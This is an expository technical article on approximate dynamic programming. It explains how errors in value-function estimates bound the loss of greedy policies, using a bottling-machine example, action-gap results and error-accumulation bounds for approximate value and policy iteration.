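# Performance-loss bounds in approximate dynamic programming and what a near-optimal value guarantees about behaviour

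## Markov decision processes, value functions and two meanings of near-optimal

Dynamic programming is a method for making a sequence of decisions. It computes the long-run value of each situation, then picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and future value. Approximate dynamic programming does the same with estimates, because in most practical problems nobody can compute the exact values. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, is approximate dynamic programming. The field's theorems about how much reward can be lost by using estimates rely on a few definitions.

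### The model and its value functions

The underlying model, a Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which loses no generality and simplifies the arithmetic.

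A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Following it produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If each reward is at most 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is written V_max. The same number is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

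As an example, suppose a bottling machine has two states, working and jammed, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. When the machine is working, the operator can run it at full speed for a reward of 1 per step or at half speed for 0.5, and it keeps working either way. When it is jammed, the operator can clear the jam or wait. Both actions earn nothing, but clearing the jam returns the machine to working at the next step, while waiting leaves it jammed.

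The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the first action is a and π chooses all later ones. The run-and-wait policy runs at full speed when working and waits when jammed. Its value is 10 in the working state, where it earns 1 at every step, and 0 in the jam, where it earns nothing. Its Q-value for clearing the jam is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so clearing the jam once and then following the same policy would raise the expected return from 0 to 9, close to the working state's 10.

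V*(s) and Q*(s,a) are the highest values that any policy can reach. For the machine, V* is 10 when it is working and 9 when it is jammed. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning* that a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state attains V*(s) from every state, so there is no trade-off between states. This holds even when the alternatives include policies that use randomness and the whole past. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such a policy "uniformly optimal". It exists because of the Markov property, which means that the remaining problem depends only on the present state, whatever happened before.

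A greedy policy with respect to some value function V picks in each state the action with the largest r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). It looks one step ahead and uses V as the value of everything after that. Scherrer and Lesner (2012) note in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to V*. Anyone who knows V* and the transition probabilities therefore needs to plan only one step ahead.

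The action gap, V*(s) − Q*(s,a), is the return lost by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | full speed | 1 | working | 10 | 0 |
| Working | half speed | 0.5 | working | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Jammed | clear | 0 | working | 9 | 0 |
| Jammed | wait | 0 | jammed | 8.1 | 0.9 |

*Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the same difference for every action but calls it the "value gap", while *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) uses "action gap" only for the difference between the best action and the second best. The 2019 paper also objects that the quantity covers only one departure from the optimal action, so it does not measure the difference between two policies. In the machine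 example, waiting once loses 0.9, but waiting at every step loses 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 + ... = 9, which is the entire value of the jammed state.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that, in problems with two actions, the wrong choice loses more value when the action gap is larger, but a learner is also less likely to confuse the actions because their values lie further apart. This is only a tendency, and it assumes that the estimates are about equally accurate across states. A learner with poor estimates in the jammed state can easily miss a difference of 0.9.

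The last definition is occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …]

The factor 1−γ makes the shares sum to 1. If the machine starts jammed and the operator clears the jam, the jammed state has an occupancy of 0.1 (from the first step alone) and the working state has 0.9. Under run-and-wait from the same start, the jammed state has an occupancy of 1. Occupancy depends on the policy and the starting state, and both matter a good deal once there are errors.

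### The Bellman update and exact solutions

How does one find V*? The standard tool, named after Richard Bellman, is an update that turns any guess V into a new guess TV:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The Bellman update computes the value of the best action in the current state, assuming that V gives the correct value of the next state. V* is the only function that this update leaves unchanged.

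Each update multiplies the guess's error, meaning its largest difference from V* over all states, by at most γ. *Value Iteration*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives the short proof. Suppose that two guesses V and V′ differ by at most δ in any state. Fix a state s and let a be the best action there according to V. Then (TV)(s) equals r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). Since (TV′)(s) is a maximum over all actions, it is at least r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V′(s′). The rewards cancel when we subtract, so (TV)(s) exceeds (TV′)(s) by at most γ times an average of the differences V(s′) − V′(s′). Each difference is at most δ, so this bound is at most γδ. Swapping V and V′ gives the same limit in the other direction. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. The bound on the guess's error follows by setting V′ = V*, since TV* = V*.

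Value iteration simply repeats this update. For the bottling machine, suppose the initial guess is 0 in both states, where the true values are 10 for working and 9 for jammed. The first update gives 1 for working and 0 for jammed, the second gives 1.9 and 0.9, and the third gives 2.71 and 1.71. After k updates, both values are too low by exactly 10 × 0.9^k, so reducing the error to 0.1 takes 44 updates. The general formula in Chen and colleagues, (1/(1−γ)) × ln(initial error / target error), gives an upper bound of 46. The formula includes the horizon but has no term for the number of states.

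The greedy policy becomes optimal much sooner than the values do. After one update the values are 1 and 0, each nine too low, but the greedy policy is already optimal. Clearing the jam has an estimated value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, waiting has an estimated value of 0, and full speed still beats half speed. Before that update, both states have value 0, so clearing and waiting are tied, and a greedy policy may choose to wait forever. Two value functions with errors of similar size (10 and 9) can therefore lead to return losses of 9 and zero respectively. The way errors are spread across states matters because an error common to all states doesn't change the ranking of actions.

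Policy iteration instead alternates between computing the value of the current policy exactly and switching to the greedy policy for that value. Suppose the machine starts with a poor policy, running at half speed when working and waiting when jammed. This policy has values 5 when working and 0 when jammed. Under those values, full speed looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 against 5 for half speed, and clearing looks worth 4.5 against 0 for waiting, so the operator changes both actions. The new policy has values 10 and 9 and is greedy for them, so the procedure stops. Each round yields a policy at least as good as the last in every state, and a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies (four here), so policy iteration ends at an exact optimum. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) dates both algorithms to the 1950s.

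### Why large problems force approximation

Although the number of updates does not grow with the number of states, large systems are still a problem because each update has to visit every state and try every action. This is manageable for small systems. For example, Van Roy solves a queue with room for 20 waiting customers and two service speeds at γ = 0.99. The optimal policy uses the slow speed when up to 12 customers are waiting and the fast speed when there are more.

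Agarwal and colleagues give a conversational agent as an example of an MDP, in which the state is the transcript of the conversation so far. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, too many for any computer to store a table with an entry for each. Knowing the rules perfectly does not remove this difficulty. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, lists chess, Go and backgammon among the environments with simple, fully known rules, and observes that in large problems of this kind one can rarely write the model as a table of rewards and transition probabilities. Where the rules are unknown, the learner has to estimate them or the values from samples, which adds a second source of error.

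Some problems don't need a table with an entry for every state. In linear-quadratic control, where the state moves linearly and the costs are quadratic, the value function stays quadratic from one update to the next. In the one-dimensional version that Van Roy works through, a single coefficient replaces an infinite table. Few problems have such a simple structure, so the usual approach is to fit a function with far fewer parameters than there are states, often a neural network, to the values at the states the learner has sampled. The fitted function may generalise well or badly to the other states. Scherrer and Lesner model the result as the exact update plus an error term, v_{k+1} = Tv_k + ε_{k+1}. With this error, the method is no longer guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, though it may still reach one that is nearly optimal.

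### Near-optimal on average and near-optimal in every state

"Nearly optimal" has two meanings, and the literature uses both. Let μ be the distribution of starting states, and write μ(V) for the average of V under μ. A policy is near-optimal on average if

μ(V* − V^π) ≤ ε

and near-optimal in every state if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for all s.

Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, choose between the two meanings according to the data available. When the learner can query a simulator at any state and action, they ask for accuracy in every state. When the learner has only a fixed log of someone else's past behaviour, their guarantee covers the average over μ. This guarantee is much weaker, but it is reasonable because a log may contain almost nothing about some states.

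The bottling machine shows how much weaker the average criterion is. Suppose the machine starts in the working state with probability 0.99 and jammed with probability 0.01, and again follows run-and-wait. The return gap is 0 from the working state and 9 from the jam, so the average gap is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, less than 1% of V_max. The policy is excellent by the average criterion, even though it loses the entire achievable return when the machine starts jammed.

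A policy that is within ε of optimal in every state is also within ε on average over μ. Conversely, an average gap of ε limits the gap at a particular start s to ε/μ(s), because no policy beats V* in any state and so the gaps cannot cancel. For the jam this bound is 0.09/0.01 = 9, which run-and-wait attains exactly. The bound weakens as μ(s) shrinks, and there is no bound where μ(s) = 0. If the machine always starts out working, run-and-wait has an average gap of zero and so counts as optimal for that μ, although its gap from the jam is still 9. A uniformly optimal policy exists, but maximising the average over that μ gives no reason to prefer it to run-and-wait.

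A state may be absent from μ and still occur during operation. Suppose the machine always starts in working order, but each step at full speed jams it with probability 1 in 1,000. The optimal value from the start is then about 9.99, and run-and-wait achieves about 9.91, a gap of 0.08. From the jammed state, the gap is about 8.99. Under run-and-wait, the machine is certain to jam eventually, after 1,000 steps on average, and the jam is never cleared. The gap at the start is small because discounting, with an effective horizon of ten steps, removes nearly all of that later loss from the return.

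The distribution μ need not match the starting states that occur in practice. Kakade studies learners that can reset to states drawn from a fixed distribution, and evaluates their policies under that same distribution. He says this is especially useful when the distribution supplies the states where good performance matters. If the jam has half the weight in μ, the average gap of run-and-wait in the original machine rises from 0.09 to 4.5. Weighting μ this way works only for dangerous states that someone has anticipated and can set up as starting points.

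The first question is how large the return gap can get when the value function behind a greedy policy is off by ε. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives the classical answer for the worst state, which is 2γ/(1−γ) times ε. The second question is what a small return gap, in either sense, implies about the policy's actions, especially in a state like the jam.

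## How an error in the value function becomes a loss of return

A fitted value function is almost never exactly right, and a greedy policy acts on its errors at every step. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors could therefore make performance arbitrarily bad. Their theorem excludes this for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. If an estimate V̂ differs from V* by at most ε in every state, and π is a greedy policy for V̂, then

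V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ) for every state s.

Dimitri Bertsekas published a slightly weaker bound in a 1987 textbook, and Singh and Yee tightened it by a factor of γ. The theorem guarantees near-optimality in every state, including states like the bottling machine's jam. But it also requires V̂ to be within ε of V* in every state, even those the learner has never visited.

### The proof

The argument looks only at the state where the greedy policy loses most. Call this state z, and write L(s) for the loss V*(s) − V^π(s), so that L(z) is at least as large as any other L(s). Let a be an optimal action in z and b the action that the greedy policy takes there. Since π is greedy for V̂, action b looks at least as good as a:

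r(z,a) + γ Σ P(s′|z,a) V̂(s′) ≤ r(z,b) + γ Σ P(s′|z,b) V̂(s′)

V̂ is nowhere lower than V* − ε and nowhere higher than V* + ε. Putting V* − ε on the left can only make the left side smaller, and putting V* + ε on the right can only make the right side larger, so the inequality still holds. The probabilities sum to 1, so each ε contributes exactly γε:

Q*(z,a) − γε ≤ Q*(z,b) + γε

Because a is optimal, Q*(z,a) equals V*(z), and the action gap of b is therefore at most 2γε. The greedy policy may go on making mistakes after b, so its full loss in z is this action gap plus the discounted average loss in the states that follow:

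L(z) = [V*(z) − Q*(z,b)] + γ Σ P(s′|z,b) L(s′) ≤ 2γε + γL(z)

The last step holds because z is the state with the largest loss, so the loss at any later state is at most L(z). Subtracting γL(z) from both sides and dividing by 1−γ gives L(z) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ), which therefore bounds the loss at every state.

The factor of 2 arises because V̂ can be too low after the optimal action and too high after the greedy one. The numerator includes γ because V̂ is applied to the next state, so its error is discounted by one step, while the immediate reward is known exactly. Dividing by 1−γ allows for the same mistake at every step. Singh and Yee compare the greedy policy to one that loses about twice the approximation error per step.

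### Estimates of Q and other sources of error

Q-learning and related algorithms estimate Q* directly, without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities in advance. Suppose that Q̂ is within ε of Q* for every state and action. The greedy policy takes b in state z only if Q̂(z,b) ≥ Q̂(z,a), so the action gap of b is at most 2ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). The numerator no longer contains γ because the error now affects the whole value of an action, including its immediate reward. The bound for V is a special case. Looking one step ahead with V̂ produces action values that are off by at most γε, and substituting γε for ε in the Q bound gives 2γε/(1−γ).

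Other errors add terms to the bound. If the rewards used to choose actions are accurate only to within α, Singh and Yee's bound grows by 2α/(1−γ). If the policy picks actions whose one-step value is up to η below the best, because finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, *Upper bounds on policy loss* adds η/(1−γ). Both terms remain even when V̂ is perfect. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) studies methods that combine a neural network for V with a separate predictive model for the lookahead. It constructs a case in which errors in the resulting action scores keep the loss above a fixed positive value.

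*The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extends the analysis to problems where a policy is scored by its worst outcome instead of its expected return.

### A problem that attains the bound

A problem with only two states attains the bound exactly, so no smaller bound that depends only on γ and ε can hold for every problem. *Upper bounds on policy loss* describes the bound as quite likely loose, and for most problems it probably is.

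In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of −2γε and leads back to A, while "move" gives 0 and leads to B, where every reward is 0. The optimal policy moves at once, so V* is 0 in both states. Suppose the estimated values are +ε for A and −ε for B. Staying then has an estimated value of −2γε + γε = −γε, and moving has the same estimated value, 0 − γε = −γε, so a greedy policy may stay. If it does, it loses 2γε at every step, for a total discounted loss of 2γε/(1−γ). If the reward for staying is slightly higher than −2γε, a greedy policy must stay, and its loss can still be arbitrarily close to the bound.

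With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, adding 0.9 to every reward puts the rewards between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of policies. The reward is then 0 for staying in A, and 0.9 for moving to B and for each step in B. The true value of both states is 9, and the estimates are 9.5 for A and 8.5 for B. Both actions in A therefore have an estimated value of 8.55, so a greedy policy may stay there for ever. That policy has a return of 0, so an error of less than 6% of the true value has led to the loss of the entire return.

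Most of that loss comes from the loop. Suppose the wrong action led to a third state, C, which also gives a reward of 0.9 per step forever and has an estimated value of 9.5. The two actions would still tie, but the policy could choose the wrong one only once, and the loss would be 0.9 instead of 9.

### When the bound excludes nothing

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than V_max = 1/(1−γ). Dividing the bound by V_max gives 2γε, so the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 1/(2γ), which is slightly more than half the largest one-step reward when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 19.8 out of a possible 100.

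| γ | V_max | Bound at ε = 0.1 | Vacuous from ε = | The same as a share of V_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.556 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.8 | 0.505 | 0.51% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 199.8 | 0.5005 | 0.05% |

As the horizon grows, the values grow but the threshold barely changes. At γ = 0.999, an estimate of a value near 1,000 must be within about 0.5 of the true value in every state for the theorem to rule anything out.

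*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, for γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the value function yields at most a 198% error in the value of the policy, a bound it calls "pessimistic but finite". Finiteness offers little reassurance, because every policy's loss is finite when rewards are bounded and discounted. If 1% means 1% of V_max, which is 100 here, then ε is 1 and the bound is 198, nearly twice the largest possible loss.

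Planning further ahead tightens the bound somewhat. Each extra step of exact lookahead applies one more Bellman update to V̂, which multiplies its worst-case error, and therefore the bound, by γ. Halving the bound takes 7 extra steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. The number of action sequences to compare usually grows exponentially with search depth, so deeper lookahead is least practical when the horizon is long and the bound is weakest.

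ε is a distance to V*, which is unknown in a problem that needs approximation. Singh and Yee replace ε with a quantity based on the Bellman residual, which multiplies the bound by another factor of 1/(1−γ).

### Large errors that cost nothing

Although a small error guarantees a small loss, the loss can also be small when the error is large. If γ = 0.99 and the estimate exceeds V* by 50 in every state, the bound on the loss is 9,900. Yet every action's lookahead value rises by the same 49.5, so the greedy policy is still optimal. An estimate of Q can even be off by a different amount in each state without causing any loss, as long as the error is the same for every action in that state.

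An error shared by all states does not affect the greedy policy, so we can subtract it before applying the theorem. The span is the largest value of V̂ − V* over all states minus the smallest. Subtracting the midpoint of these two values from V̂ leaves a worst-case error of half the span, so the loss is at most γ × span/(1−γ).

For value iteration on the bottling machine, the ordinary bound on the loss is 180 under the initial guess and 162 after one update. The initial errors are 10 and 9, so their span is 1 and the span bound is 9, which equals the loss from waiting in the jam for ever. After one update, both the span and the loss are zero.

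Large errors may also be harmless because they lie in states that the policy rarely visits. MIT's *Value Function Approximation and Policy Performance* (2004), a lecture note, describes a queue whose long-run cost curves upwards with its length, and considers two straight-line approximations. One minimises the worst-case error, so it fits very long queues but is inaccurate for most other lengths. The other fits short queues and misses long ones badly. Under the optimal policy, the probability of a given length falls exponentially as length increases, so the note suggests that the second line may lead to a policy that performs better on average. This argument gives no assurance for a system that starts with a very long queue.

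### Action gaps

The proof of the Q version gives a sharper result than the theorem. If Q̂ is within ε of Q* everywhere, the greedy policy can only choose actions whose gap is at most 2ε. So if every suboptimal action has a gap above 2ε, the greedy policy is exactly optimal. For an estimate of V with error ε, the threshold is 2γε.

In the bottling machine, running at half speed has an action gap of 0.5 and waiting in the jam has a gap of 0.9. The table shows the largest loss over both starting states for each worst-case error in Q̂, when the policy may choose the worse action in a tie.

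| Error in Q̂ | Possible mistakes | Largest loss | Bound 2ε/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | none | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | half speed | 5 | 5 |
| 0.40 | half speed | 5 | 8 |
| 0.45 | half speed, waiting | 9 | 9 |

The bound grows linearly with the error, while the true worst-case loss grows in steps and equals the bound where a new mistake becomes possible. Reducing the error from 0.25 to 0.24 therefore removes a potential loss of 5, while the larger reduction from 0.44 to 0.26 may not lower the loss at all.

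Every finite problem has an error level below which the greedy policy is optimal. Mansour (2000), in *Large State Space*, proves this from the classical bound. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the suboptimal ones have a smallest loss, and once 2γε/(1−γ) falls below that loss, the greedy policy must be optimal. But in a large problem, some two actions are likely to be almost equally good, and the required error level may then be far too small to reach.

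Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, deals with this by allowing some small gaps, provided they are rare. He considers problems with two actions and weights each state by how often the optimal policy visits it in the long run. His condition is that, for every t > 0, the states with a gap between 0 and t have a total weight of at most c × t^ζ. A larger ζ means fewer near-ties. A wrong choice then costs at most 2ε at the time, and the policy can only make one in states whose total weight is at most c × (2ε)^ζ. Multiplying the two gives

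average loss ≤ C × c × (2ε)^(1+ζ),

where C is a coverage coefficient, summed over future steps with discounting, that compares the states the policies reach with those the optimal policy visits. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

Farahmand illustrates the effect with value iteration on a random walk along a chain of 500 states at γ = 0.95. The value error after k iterations shrinks roughly like γ^k, whereas the average loss of the greedy policy shrinks roughly like γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 iterations reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to about 0.9%. Policies in reinforcement learning likewise often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off.

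He also states that a slight change to the proof gives the same rate for the worst state, with 1/(1−γ) in place of C. That does not follow from the condition above, which gives no weight to states that the optimal policy never visits in the long run. The bottling machine is a counterexample. Under the optimal policy it is always working in the long run, and the gap there is 0.5, so the condition holds with ζ = 3 and c = 8. If the reward for waiting in the jam is 0.8 instead of 0, the action gap of waiting shrinks to 0.1. An error of 0.05 in Q̂ is then enough to make the operator wait for ever, which reduces the return by 1, whereas the claimed worst-state bound would be 0.008. The bound on the average still holds only because C is infinite whenever the machine might start jammed.

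Kolomeytsev proves that, under a similar condition with exponent α, an error of size Λ in the action scores leads to an action-selection error of order Λ^(1+α/p), where a larger p puts more emphasis on the worst states. For a plain average, p is 1 and the exponent is 1+α, as in Farahmand's result. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 1 and the benefit of rare near-ties disappears. Kolomeytsev also uses a one-step example to prove that the exponent cannot be improved. Rare near-ties thus make a good average return easier to reach, but they don't reduce the loss in the states where they occur.

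Action gaps can differ greatly between states of the same problem. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Wasting one step right next to the goal reduces the return by 0.1, but wasting one 50 steps away reduces it by only about 0.0006. With an error of 0.01 in Q̂, the greedy policy is certain to take the last step correctly but may never head for the goal from far away. The loss of return from there is still below 0.006, and Singh and Yee warn that such a small loss need not amount to "near success" in the task. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines the common belief that low discount factors hurt learning because they shrink the gaps. After testing both the absolute size of the gaps and their size relative to the action values, it proposes their variation across states as the explanation.

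*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposes modified updates that widen the gaps between learned action values while preserving an optimal policy, and reports much better performance from the resulting greedy policies. The learned values no longer approximate Q*, and a wrong action still loses as much return as before. The updates can also make an early error last longer. In a chain experiment in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022), a larger immediate reward at one end of the chain initially made the wrong action look best in several states. One such update produced a mean gap of 163.33, against 1.65 for the ordinary Bellman update, but was slower to correct this error and needed 138 iterations instead of 78 to reach the optimal values.

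*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) weighs how much return a mistake loses against how likely the mistake is, and concludes that a greedy policy loses return only where the action gap and the noise in the estimates are of similar size. But small gaps add up. At γ = 0.99, a policy that repeats an action with a gap of 0.05 at every step loses 5 in discounted return. Mistakes can also occur where the gap is large. According to the paper, repeated updates can carry a bias from one state to the next, until an action with a large gap looks best because it leads to a region whose values are far too high.

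## How errors build up over repeated approximate updates

The bound 2γε/(1−γ) applies to a value function within ε of V*, but learning algorithms don't start with one. They compute each estimate from the previous one, so an error made in one round affects the next. A designer can hope to control only the error that each round adds, so in this section ε instead stands for the largest such error over all states and rounds.

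In approximate value iteration, each round is an exact Bellman update plus an error, V_{k+1} = TV_k + ε_{k+1}. Approximate policy iteration estimates the value of the current policy, V_k = V^{π_k} + ε_k, and then switches to a greedy policy for V_k. As the number of rounds grows, both methods have the same limit on the loss in the worst state:

2γε/(1−γ)²

The bound for repeated approximate updates is 1/(1−γ) times the one-step bound, which is a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

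### Value iteration

Let E_k be the largest difference between V_k and V* over all states. The exact update multiplies this difference by at most γ, and the new error adds at most ε, so E_{k+1} ≤ γE_k + ε. Applying this k times gives

E_k ≤ γ^k E₀ + (1 + γ + … + γ^{k−1})ε

Each round's error carries into later rounds but is multiplied by γ each time, so the initial error fades and the bound on the total error approaches ε/(1−γ). The loss of a policy that is greedy with respect to the resulting estimate is up to 2γ/(1−γ) times the value error, as before, so it can reach 2γε/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.9, the value error can reach 10ε and the loss 180ε.

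Lesner and Scherrer (2018), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, also give the bound after k rounds. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and an initial error of 10, it is 1.8 + 198 × 0.9^k. It drops below V_max, which is 10 here, after 31 rounds and reaches 1.98 after 67. Further rounds barely lower it, because only a smaller ε reduces the remaining 1.8.

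Older errors affect the current estimate less than recent ones. At γ = 0.9, an error made 22 rounds ago has less than a tenth of its original weight. At γ = 0.99, that takes 230 rounds. A learner can therefore use rough fits early on, provided that the later ones are accurate.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound becomes vacuous at ε = (1−γ)/(2γ), which is 0.056 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0051 at γ = 0.99. Unlike the threshold for a single estimate, this one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, the error in each round must be below about 0.005% of V_max for the bound to be informative.

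### Policy iteration

Policy iteration has the same constant, but the two factors of 1/(1−γ) arise in the opposite order. In value iteration, errors add up over rounds, and the final policy then acts on the accumulated error at every step. In policy iteration, each new policy acts on a single round's error at every step, and the resulting losses add up over rounds.

Let π be the current policy, and let π′ be greedy for an estimate of its value function V^π that is off by at most ε in every state. With discount factor γ, this error can lead π′ to choose an action that is up to 2γε worse than the best one, assuming π is followed afterwards. If π′ makes such a choice at every step, its value can fall below that of π by as much as 2γε/(1−γ).

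To compare π′ with the optimal policy, consider one step at a time:

- An optimal action followed by π loses at most γL.
- The greedy action followed by π loses at most 2γε more.
- Continuing with π′ instead of π can cost a further γ × 2γε/(1−γ).

The last two items sum to 2γε/(1−γ), so the new loss is at most γL + 2γε/(1−γ). Repeating this recursion leads to 2γε/(1−γ)².

The recursion also explains why policy iteration tends to improve at first and then fluctuate. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the new loss is at most 0.9L + 0.18. If L is above 1.8, the worst-case loss must fall. If L is below 1.8, it can rise again in the next round, and the policies may never settle.

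Early improvement is often much faster than the recursion guarantees. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* describes policy iteration as jumping to the value of the new policy, while value iteration takes one step towards it. In the bottling machine example, one exact round replaced the worst policy with the best.

These jumps make the method sensitive to small errors. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two states, whose rewards are 0 and 1, and two actions, staying and changing state. If the estimate for the first state is slightly higher, the greedy policy stays there and leaves the rewarding state. If the estimate for the second state is slightly higher, the policy leaves the first state and stays in the rewarding one. At γ = 0.9, the first policy's values are 0 and 1 and the second's are 9 and 10, so two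 almost identical estimates can produce values that differ by 9 in both states. The paper also covers methods between the two classical ones. These methods update the current policy's value a fixed number of times before changing the policy, and Lesner and Scherrer show that the limit is the same whatever that number is.

If the policies converge, the bound improves to 2γε/(1−γ), because π and π′ are then the same policy and the recursion no longer includes the loss from continuing with π′ instead of π. The bound for value iteration improves by the same factor if its estimates converge. Some ways of approximating V ensure convergence, such as state aggregation, which assigns a single value to each group of similar states. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that the resulting values are within ε/(1−γ) of V*, where ε here is the largest difference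 in V* between two states in the same group. If V* varies by at most 0.1 within each group and γ = 0.9, the values are off by at most 1.

Recent work on continuous control derives similar recursions. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) bounds each new error by γ times the previous one plus a term for how far the new policy falls short of the greedy choice. *Finite-difference neural policy iteration for high-dimensional degenerate Hamilton--Jacobi equations* (2026) keeps each round's error as a separate term, with a weight that shrinks geometrically with age, whereas an earlier analysis used the largest error of any round. *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) proves, through a geometric series like the one above, that the total error stays bounded as rounds continue, though it describes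 this as error that "does not accumulate over policy iterations". The bound can still be many times the error of one round, and it holds only if the multiplying factor, which depends on constants of the problem, is below 1.

### A chain that reaches the limit

A tighter proof cannot remove the squared horizon from the bound. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis showed this for policy iteration in a 1996 textbook, using a chain of states as an example, and Scherrer and Lesner show that the same chain works for value iteration.

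The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 leads back to itself with a reward of 0. In every other state i, the policy can move to state i−1 for a reward of 0, or stay for a negative reward of

r_i = −2ε(γ + γ² + … + γ^{i−1})

Moving is always optimal, so V* is 0 everywhere. Value iteration starts with these values, and in round k it makes an error of −ε in state k and +ε in state k+1.

At γ = 0.9, the first round leaves estimates of −ε for state 1 and +ε for state 2. In state 2, moving has an estimated value of −0.9ε. Staying gives a reward of −1.8ε and returns to state 2, so its estimated value is −1.8ε + 0.9ε = −0.9ε. The two actions tie, so a greedy policy may stay in state 2 forever, losing 18ε.

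The second round carries both errors one state up the chain and adds new ones. The estimate is now −0.9ε − ε = −1.9ε at state 2 and +1.9ε at state 3. The tie is now at state 3, where staying loses 3.42ε per step.

| Round | Where the policy may stay | Value error there | Cost of staying, per step | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 2 | 1.0ε | 1.8ε | 18ε |
| 2 | state 3 | 1.9ε | 3.4ε | 34ε |
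| 10 | state 11 | 6.5ε | 11.7ε | 117ε |
| 50 | state 51 | 9.9ε | 17.9ε | 179ε |
| Limit | | 10ε | 18ε | 180ε |

After every round, the policy takes the optimal action in all states but one. Each round corrects the previous mistake and introduces a new one, with a larger loss, one state further up. After 50 rounds, a system that starts in any of the first 50 states loses nothing. One that starts in state 51 loses 179ε, and those that start higher up lose part of that amount because they move down the chain to state 51 and stay there.

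If ε is 1/18, or about 0.056, adding 1 to every reward puts the rewards between 0 and 1. V_max is then 10, and the loss approaches 10, which is the entire return from the affected state, even though the error in each round is only about half a percent of V_max. With a single estimate, the same loss required an error ten times as large.

The chain example requires a very specific pattern of errors, which have opposite signs in neighbouring states and move up by one state each round. Scherrer and Lesner report a common belief that the bound is too conservative for practical applications. The example does not refute that belief, but it proves that no theorem based only on γ and ε can give a tighter bound for the latest policy of either method.

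### Cycling through past policies

One way round the chain is to run a different policy. Scherrer and Lesner propose keeping the last m policies and cycling through them, newest first. The policy from the latest round picks the first action, the one before it picks the second, and after m steps the cycle starts again. The limit on the loss becomes

2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m))

With m = 1, this equals the old limit, 2γε/(1−γ)². As m grows, it falls towards 2γε/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.9 is a drop from 180ε to 18ε.

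In the chain, the newest policy may still stay in state 51 and lose almost 18ε. But the previous policy chooses the next action, and its only mistake is in state 50, so the system moves on from state 51. When the system reaches state 50, an older policy chooses the action and the system moves on again. The loss therefore occurs once instead of at every step.

More generally, value iteration approximates the return of the whole sequence of policies. V_k comes from one step of the newest policy followed by the value V_{k−1}, which came from one step of the policy before it, and so on. V_k may therefore be a poor estimate of the return from running only the newest policy forever. For a long cycle of these policies, V_k is within about ε/(1−γ) of the cycle's actual return. It is also within ε/(1−γ) of V*, so the cycle loses at most about 2ε/(1−γ).

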